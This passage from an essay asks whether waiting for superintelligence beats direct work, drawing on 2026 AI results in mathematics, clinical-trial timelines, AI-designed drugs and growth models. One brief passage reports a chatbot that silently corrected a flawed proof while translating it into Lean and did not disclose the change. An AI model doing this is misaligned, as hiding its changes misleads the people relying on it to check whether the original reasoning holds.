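Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three more results claimed on 26 October. One was a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn around and had been settled only up to three dimensions. Another was a disproof of a famous hypothesis about how hard certain computations must be. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the standard account of subatomic particles, exists as rigorous mathematics.

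This is strong evidence that more machine intelligence speeds up mathematics. It gives less support to waiting for superintelligence, because these systems are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, and a later superintelligence cannot speed up the proof of any theorem they have already proved.

Improving AI has sometimes been a faster way to solve a problem than working on it directly. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls making little progress on the question with GPT 5.5. About a month later, a newer OpenAI model produced an answer.

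Mathematicians working directly on the Navier–Stokes problem with ordinary AI tools may have been close to the proof that OpenAI announced. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year with AI assistance, extending constructions that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had made by hand for simpler equations. Gamburd notes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that Buckmaster described this work publicly twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and that OpenAI's system built its strategy from a human research programme. Buckmaster and Alpöge have alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

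### What stays slow

By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among those not checked in Lean.

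A valid Lean proof can establish a theorem without showing that the informal proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The statement is true, but their proof used the wrong factorisation, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The chatbot replaced it with the right one without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof.

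They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate differs between the two in both content and method. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. The theorem therefore looks fairly secure, but the 166 pages that people would read to learn why it is true still need ordinary review.

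With Yang–Mills, the difficulty was in stating the theorem. In an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI says its models had a written proof on 9 September and finished putting it into Lean on 16 October. A committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's later statement, explains that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

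Their verdict has not ended the argument over what the prize problem requires, which a computer can't settle by checking the code again. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official description excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory.

In Jones's terms, the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to establishing what they prove. A superintelligence could do much of that work too, including writing proofs that people can follow. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that it takes human judgement to decide what to prove and whether a formal statement means what people intended. A machine could judge these things better than people do, but human judgement is still needed for as long as people have to decide whether to trust the machine's. That decision is also part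 of establishing that the machine is aligned.

Choosing questions may already be partly automated. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the very specific questions in the October release, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked. A system that both poses and answers questions can produce many results that few people need, much as AI coding tools produced iPhone apps that few people used. But the release also included advances related to three of the remaining Millennium problems, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that the one on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human author "an instant Fields Medal", the field's highest honour, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

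Human understanding is the slowest step. Yuen presumes that the proof of his own problem is correct but says he needs time to digest it. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Gamburd relays a test from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asks whether AI can find methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. Gowers observed in August that AI's successes up to then had mostly been counterexamples, found by exploring paths that people thought unpromising.

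How much the delay matters depends on what a person wants from mathematics. An engineer who needs only a reliable answer can use it at once, but someone who wants to know why the answer is true has to follow the reasoning first. Whether that understanding has value of its own is a separate question.

### When thought runs out of data

The Yang–Mills proof also shows how far thought alone can advance physics. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". This is an unusually clear case of a shortage of talent holding up a problem. Yet Witten doubts the proof will change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions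 match experiments extremely well.

The question of what lies beyond today's theories is different, because there physicists face the shortage of measurements that Amodei described. Bayes's rule shows why more thinking may not help. For two theories *T*₁ and *T*₂,

P(*T*₁ | data) / P(*T*₂ | data) = [P(data | *T*₁) / P(data | *T*₂)] × [P(*T*₁) / P(*T*₂)].

If both theories give the existing data the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data do not change the odds. A superintelligence could still prefer the simpler theory, find a contradiction in one of them, or notice that they predict different results for a measurement already in an archive.

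Progress in physics has been delayed both by missing theories and by missing equipment. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions, but no one could explain why until Einstein did 56 years later. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it 48 years later, once they had a machine that could. More intelligence might have removed most of the first delay but much less of the second.

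Experiments in particle physics can take decades to build and run. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, hopes to build the Future Circular Collider near Geneva. Under the plan in its 2025 feasibility study, member states would decide around 2028 whether to build a ring tunnel about 91 kilometres long. Construction would start in the early 2030s, and electrons and positrons would begin colliding in the mid-2040s. The machine would run for about 15 years, and a proton collider in the same tunnel would follow in the 2070s.

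Superintelligent AI could shorten the time needed to design a particle collider, develop its magnets and analyze the results. It could plan the digging better, but crews or robots would still have to remove the rock, and governments would still have to agree to pay. Running time would also be hard to shorten, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of collisions, so halving the error takes four times as many collisions.

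The plan takes about 20 years to reach the first collisions and 15 more to collect the data. Suppose a superintelligence existed today and cut the first period to 10 years, then extracted enough information from each collision to halve the second. Physicists would then have their answers in 17.5 years instead of 35. These savings are guesses, but they would have to be far off for the speed-up to be anything like taking 88 hours on a 90-year-old problem.

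Amodei expects AI to find ways around slow steps. A superintelligence might, for example, design a much smaller accelerator, and the money spent digging a tunnel for a large one would then be wasted. But if the tunnel were still needed, physicists who had waited for superintelligence before starting to dig would have lost those years.

### Limits on any reasoner

Better data do not remove every limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀e^(λ*t*), where λ measures how quickly neighbouring paths separate. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

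*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If forecast errors double every two days, making the first measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more precise by about 40. More intelligence does not change the doubling time, but it may help in other ways. Averages can be predictable when details are not, and someone who can steer a system has less need to predict it, as when a spacecraft corrects its course on the way.

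Other problems are hard even with perfect information, because they seem to need too many steps. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps, and with 300 variables there are more settings than atoms in the observable universe. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(ε*n*) for some fixed ε above zero.

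This is the hypothesis that OpenAI claimed to have disproved in October, and Anthropic's AI produced a disproof too. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, though one that still refutes the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the refutations and give the new running time as

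2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* falls towards zero as *n* grows, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant left out, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. Even with his improvements, and with only as many conditions as variables, it would need about 2⁴²⁰ conditions. The preprint has a single author, who wrote it with Anthropic's models, but his figure would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for the method to be usable.

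Most of the practical limits therefore stand. Brunner and colleagues show that an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, survives and supports nearly the same lower bounds for many other problems. The P versus NP question, which asks whether 3-SAT has a truly fast method, also remains open. Still, AI systems overturned a belief about every possible algorithm that was widely held by experts, which is a reason to be wary of arguments that rest on a conjectured limit.

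These limits mostly concern the worst cases. Software already solves many large 3-SAT problems that arise in practice, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Some limits are theorems, such as Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. These theorems mean that even a superintelligence could not solve every problem. But human mathematicians and their computers face the same limits, so the theorems give the direct route no advantage.

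## Curing disease and slowing ageing

Developing a new medicine takes both thought, which is almost all a proof needs, and slow physical work, like the decades of digging and measuring that a particle collider needs. Someone has to work out what might help, and then patients have to take it for long enough to show whether it does.

In the best-known forecast, Amodei predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He bases this on his view that most progress comes from a few broadly useful tools, that few people discover them, often years later than they could have, and that many researchers could look for them at once. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much in their field, because better analysis can't make up for poor data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that also designs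 experiments, invents measurement methods, and directs robots or people in the laboratory.

Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because a sequence of experiments takes a minimum amount of time. Running more experiments side by side teaches researchers more at each step but doesn't shorten the steps. He is therefore open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stay only slightly above the best human level for those years. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks the other limits will matter more by then.

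Some of his predictions would require more than the century of progress he wants to compress. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and he infers that ordinary science would eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, but the 95 per cent reduction he thinks possible would take nearly 150.

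### From target to approval

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published *How to improve R&D productivity*, which models drug development using industry data and the company's own. The model starts when researchers have chosen a target, usually a protein they think contributes to a disease.

| Stage | What happens | Years | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | Researchers screen for molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% |
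| Hit to lead | Chemists select and improve the most promising | 1.5 | 75% |
| Lead optimisation | They adjust strength, absorption and safety | 2 | 85% |
| Preclinical | They test for harm in animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I | A few dozen people, often healthy, take it to test safety and dose | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see if it seems to work | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands take it, to confirm that it works | 2.5 | 70% |
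| Review and launch | A regulator examines the evidence | 1.5 | 91% |

In one model of drug development, a drug that passes every stage takes 13.5 years, and only about one project in 24 gets that far. About 12 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. In the 2026 article *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo puts the current figure at about 10 per cent, so the model is not very out of date. The model leaves out the years of basic research needed to find a drug's target, which is where Amodei expects AI to contribute most.

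Suppose that superintelligence makes thinking instantaneous and that the first three stages consist entirely of thinking. The second assumption is generous, because chemists have to make and test the molecules. This would save 4.5 years and leave 9. The share of the time that intelligence cannot shorten, *f*, is then two-thirds, so the drug arrives 1.5 times as fast.

Now suppose that trials also succeed more often. This does nothing for a drug that would have passed anyway, but patients usually wait through failures first. If a company tried one project at a time until one reached the market, then

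average wait = average time spent on an attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds.

Most attempts to develop a drug end early, so the average attempt lasts 5.1 years. Each has a 4.1 per cent chance of success, so if attempts were made one at a time, the average wait for a success would be about 125 years. If thinking took no time, the wait would fall to 42 years. Doubling the success rate in Phase II as well would cut it to 24, and if nothing ever failed it would be 9. In practice, companies around the world test many drugs at once, so real waits are much shorter, and a higher success rate saves more money than time.

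Neither change gets a drug to patients in less than nine years. That barely fits into Amodei's decade, and leaves no time to learn from one round of trials before starting the next. He allows for "a few tries", at about a year each from the start of a drug's trials to its approval. Three tries in a row would take 3 years at that pace, compared with 24 at the speeds in the table. The medical forecast therefore depends mostly on trials becoming about eight times shorter.

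### Do better drugs have faster trials?

Amodei argues that trials can be shorter when a drug works very well. Most of today's drugs, he says, barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. By contrast, regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 about nine months after the first human trial of one began, and he thinks approval should have taken about two months.

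Teslo replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if everyone is confident in a drug, someone still has to recruit a thousand patients at ten hospitals, satisfy regulators whose requirements are often unclear, ship temperature-sensitive vials across the country, and wait for side effects to develop. She compares this to London's housing shortage, which persists although people have known how to build houses for centuries.

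Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, the gradual loss of bone that mostly affects women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries imitates the disease well, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. Phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, against an average of 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Yet she counts only two such drugs in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The high success rate has not attracted investors, though cheap older drugs that already prevent many fractures are probably part of the reason.

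The osteoporosis example doesn't refute Amodei, because a drug can be very likely to work without working very well. A standard formula gives the approximate number of people that a trial needs in each of two groups:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ is the share of untreated people who have a fracture during the trial and *p*₁ is the share among treated people. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance. If 3 per cent of untreated people break a bone within three years and the drug prevents a third of those fractures, each group needs about 3,800 people. If the drug prevents nine-tenths, each group needs about 350, or the company could recruit 3,800 per group and have its answer in a little over three months.

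A much better drug can therefore make a trial much faster, as Amodei says, if the outcome is common enough or the trial large enough. The COVID-19 vaccine trials had both advantages. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people during the pandemic and counted 170 cases within four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. But a shorter trial misses harms that take years to appear. Some common osteoporosis drugs, for instance, occasionally cause unusual thigh bone fractures after long use. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but doesn't think this helps with most drugs.

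Trials can also be shortened by measuring a surrogate endpoint, a marker that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and predicts it, as bone density predicts fractures. Investors respond to shorter trials. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which found 112 per cent more private investment in blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogates, than in solid tumours, where they do so about half the time. AI could help to find such markers, but people still have to check them against real outcomes. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, until a trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths. Qualifying bone density as an endpoint took 12 years. According to Teslo, it took so long because companies kept their trial data separate, hardly anyone had a reason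 to pay for a marker that every competitor could use, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque, not because of the science.

Amodei hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, that predict what a drug will do in people. Teslo expects progress on these predictions to depend on clinical trials, since most AI systems for drug development learn from cells and animals, and near-certain predictions would require much more data from people. A simulator would have to correctly predict the results of many trials before anyone could safely use it to skip one.

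Changing the rules for clinical trials needs no new science. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, whereas in the United States the regulator also reviews the plan. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast. Software helps slightly. Buntz (2025) reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* that Novo Nordisk used Anthropic's Claude to cut the time it takes to write clinical study documents from over ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is less than 2 per cent of the 10 to 15 years he gives for developing a drug.

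Teslo's argument counts more against the strong claim than against the weak one. A superintelligence could write excellent trial rules, but legislators would still have to pass them, and people can already ask legislators to pass better rules. Anyone who gets regulators to accept a surrogate endpoint or remove a duplicate review brings cures sooner on the direct route, and also shortens the wait for cures after superintelligence arrives.

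### Why ageing is harder to test than an infection

A patient with a bacterial infection usually recovers or gets worse within days, and a laboratory can count the bacteria. Suppose an old antibiotic cures 60 per cent of patients and a new one cures 80 per cent. By the same formula, a trial needs about 80 people in each group and could finish within weeks of enrolling the last patient. Real antibiotic trials are often larger, because they test only whether the new drug is no worse than one that already works well.

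Suppose that a drug slows ageing enough to cut deaths among older people by a tenth, and that 10 per cent of untreated volunteers would die within five years. A trial to detect this effect would need about 13,500 people in each group and would have to run for five years. Even then, it would show only that the drug helps people who are already old. Finding out whether 40-year-olds on the drug live to 110 would take about 70 years.

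The proposed TAME trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, would shorten the wait by counting new cases of several age-related diseases as well as deaths, but it would still follow 3,000 people for six years. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case of a slow endpoint and says the size and length of such trials have been a major deterrent to investors.

Amodei predicts that AI-accelerated biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but concedes that this came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. He guesses that researchers most need a reliable marker of ageing that a drug cannot improve without also slowing ageing. Several "clocks"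 already estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. But a drug might change the marks and leave the arteries as they were, and researchers would have to follow people for years to rule that out.

He also notes that people might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not know it yet. They could benefit from the drug before anyone had proof that it worked, but they would have to decide whether to take it before that proof existed, and a healthy 40-year-old has more to lose from a mistake than someone with a fatal infection. Researchers can prepare for this now by collecting blood samples and health records from many people and following them for decades. A superintelligence could analyse such a collection in an afternoon, but it could not replace samples that nobody took in 2026.

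### What AI has sped up so far

AlphaFold almost completely removed one slow step in research, which was finding a protein's shape. Determining a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years, and physicists and chemists had spent decades working on ways to predict it. Researchers can now look up a predicted shape in seconds, though the predictions have not replaced laboratory work. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental measurements and found that many matched very closely, but some differed even where AlphaFold's confidence score was high. The version they examined, AlphaFold 2, also does not account for other molecules bound to the protein, which drug designers often need to see.

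Knowing a protein's shape helps mainly with the 4.5 years of the drug timeline spent finding and improving a molecule. It doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient, which is tested in Phase II, where most drugs fail. Amodei gives the example of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers know a great deal about beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but still don't fully understand how it is related to the disease.

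AI-designed drugs have also saved the most time before the trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that acts on that target. Insilico says it had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months, roughly a third of the time in Paul's model. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The highest-dose group had only 18 people, and the trial was mainly a test of safety, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the drug works.

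Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. Its designers used physics simulations and machine learning, and in December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had met its goals in two Phase III trials.

Finding out whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often requires counting failures as well as successes. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues did this for results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate. Ten trials are too few to rule out an improvement, but the early pattern suggests that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at choosing targets that matter to patients. Target choice would have to improve for failures to become rare.

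AI may also influence which questions scientists study. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower and led to 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. The researchers measured the range by how far papers spread on a map that places similar ones close together. They suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

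The productivity gap partly reflects who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists with large laboratories may do so first. The narrowing of topics is small, but it counts against one of Amodei's supporting arguments. If major discoveries often come from projects that nobody thought promising, a tool that leads scientists to crowded subjects could lead to many more papers but not many more major discoveries. Most of the papers studied also predate AI agents that can choose what to examine.

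### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic claimed to have such an agent in September 2026, when it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its agents had made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the method in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Standard software for searching genetic databases finds only features that someone has listed in advance, so experts inspect the results by eye, but they can't do this for billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could do the inspecting.

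They set the agents to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. In a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a long series of DNA repeats beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which also contains repeats. Anthropic says that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of search.

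Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his group had been studying the same enzymes since he found them in 2022, and had recognised the RNA repeats more than a year before the announcement (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, carried by The Irish Times, 2026). The group had not published this, but they had shared drafts and results with Claude while using it for code and writing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who knows Mestre's work, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. A 2023 patent application that lists Mestre as a co-inventor also covers the enzymes.

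Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the whole system. Parts of the system were already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had described one such enzyme and the DNA next to it. Mestre does not claim he can prove that his data reached the model. He told CNN, whose report Scripps News carries, that he now finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

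The evidence is stronger for Mestre's claim to have been first than for any claim of copying. Yoon and colleagues say that the session records show an agent spotting the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Outside experts could check this if they had the full records and prompts. Until they have checked, the 21 hours are not a reliable measure of how fast AI makes discoveries without help.

Even by Anthropic's account, the agents shortened only an early step. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has shown it can edit genes. Researchers turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies in turning an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge".

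The dispute may also slow science a little. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude, and Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools.

### Specialised and general systems

AlphaFold is a specialised system, whereas the agents in the enzyme search ran on a general model. Jonah Cool, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, draws the same contrast in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). He praises AlphaFold but wants AI to be part of a laboratory's daily work, handling the analysis and coordination that slow people down.

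The two kinds of system increasingly work together. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two general models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked across 15 targets, though the rate ranged from zero to 90 per cent depending on the target. Anthropic estimates the usual rate at 10 to 15 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which makes the result more credible than most company claims. That testing still takes weeks, however good the software is.

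General models also need specialised help to avoid small mistakes. For example, Anthropic's *Agents in biology* describes an agent taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, which can invalidate everything that follows. It recommends building databases that agents can navigate. R&D World reports that OpenAI has instead built GPT-Rosalind specifically for biological reasoning.

Robots could let either kind of system carry out laboratory work. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are nowhere near doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. They do better with repetitive work. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, by Singh, Lane and colleagues, describes how they combined language models, machine learning and an automated laboratory to improve two enzymes in four weeks, testing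 fewer than 500 variants of each.

Patients' groups can use all of these systems now, which speeds up the direct route and makes waiting for superintelligence less attractive. General AI has its clearest advantage where nobody knows which target to choose, because choosing one may require connecting findings from many fields. Someone still has to apply the AI to the particular disease. Anthropic says its own drug programme will work on neglected diseases that drug companies would not pursue. If the programme finds a good candidate, Anthropic will still have to find patients and pay for trials.

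## Ending poverty and factory farming

Nobody yet knows how to stop ageing, but people already know a good deal about how to reduce poverty and end factory farming. Bed nets prevent malaria, giving poor people cash reduces their poverty, and letting hens out of cages requires no new discovery. The missing things are mostly money, roads, clinics and factories, and the agreement of the people who own the farms, make the laws and buy the food. To be the fastest route to either goal, superintelligence would have to supply these things or make them unnecessary.

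### How far intelligence could raise output

The argument that AI could end poverty starts with economic growth, because most people who have escaped poverty since the 1970s lived in countries that were getting richer quickly. Amodei notes that several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. He thinks AI advisers might help poor countries match that, and that new technology could add another 10 percentage points by spreading through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. He calls 20 per cent growth a "dream scenario" and a goal. He is less confident about it than about new medicines, because economies depend more on people, including corrupt officials.

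Even in Amodei's optimistic scenario, sub-Saharan Africa would take years to catch up with richer countries. He estimates yearly output per person at about $2,000 there and $75,000 in the United States, and hopes that Africa could reach China's present level, about $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. If output per person grew by 20 per cent a year, $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year end of his range is realistic. If the 20 per cent is instead growth in total output, and the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, the figure after ten years is about $9,700. Reaching the present American level would take 20 years at 20 per cent growth, even with a constant population.

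Whether better thinking could raise output that much depends on what it has to work with. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. Total output *Y* depends on physical output *P* and intelligence output *I*:

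*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ (tau) sets how much the physical sector matters, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. When ρ is negative, the two outputs are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. For example, a better recipe helps a cook feed people only if there is food to cook. Benjamin Jones used this kind of average for the tasks in research, with θ instead of ρ.

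Kording and Marinescu's baseline values are τ = 0.20 and ρ = −0.67. Suppose that *P* and *I* both start at 1, so that output is also 1. If *P* stays fixed, a tenfold rise in intelligence output raises total output to about 4.4, and a hundredfold rise raises it to 8.7. Total output can never exceed about 11.2, because *I* is raised to a negative power, so its term shrinks towards zero as *I* grows and leaves only the physical term. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off "intelligence saturation".

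The ceiling of 11.2 is not a forecast. The paper uses an illustrative value for τ and, because nobody has measured ρ directly, takes its value from studies of how machines replace workers in American manufacturing. It also tests values of ρ from −1 to −0.1. At −1 the ceiling would be 5, and at −0.1 it would be nearly 10 million, which is too high to be a practical limit. The paper's historical evidence is better. Computers improved enormously in the 1990s and 2000s, but information technology as a whole added at most about one percentage point a year to growth.

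### If robots remove the physical limit

Output levels off only because *P* stays fixed. If the physical and intelligence sectors both grow tenfold, so does total output. In *Intelligence saturation*, a plain-language account of the model, a reader objected to Kording that if robots are held back mainly by poor control rather than by their motors and joints, better AI would soon make physical work cheap too. Kording and Marinescu point out that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, while the price of a given AI task has recently halved about every six months. But the price of robot bodies is weak evidence of what the same bodies could do with much better control.

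*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an "industrial explosion" that might follow an intelligence explosion. AI and dextrous robots would replace almost all skilled human labour, and the robots would then build more robots and the factories to make them. It would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first robots, though AI could design them and manage the workers.

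Let *K* be the stock of robots and other machines, *A* the value each unit of *K* produces in a year, and *s* the share of output that their owners reinvest. If machines need no human help and don't wear out, the stock grows by *sAK* a year. If *A* is a third and *s* is 60 per cent, it grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles about every three and a half years.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), *A* can rise with output, because machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. The growth rate then keeps rising, and output becomes infinite in finite time. This can happen even if people and machines are complements at any given level of automation, since fewer and fewer tasks need people. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something the model leaves out, such as land, minerals or waste heat, would limit output first.

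Explosive growth depends on automating nearly everything. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that growth could become ten or more times as fast only with full automation. With partial automation, the remaining human work holds output back. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economist Charles Jones and his coauthor Tonetti examine how soon the last human tasks would disappear. They treat tasks as "weak links", so even unlimited success at some tasks leaves output limited by the rest.

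If machines perform tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and become infinitely good at them while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so Kording and Marinescu's value of ρ corresponds to a σ of 0.6. The formula gives these multiples:

| Share of the economy that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
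|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Four-fifths | 2.0 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 89 |

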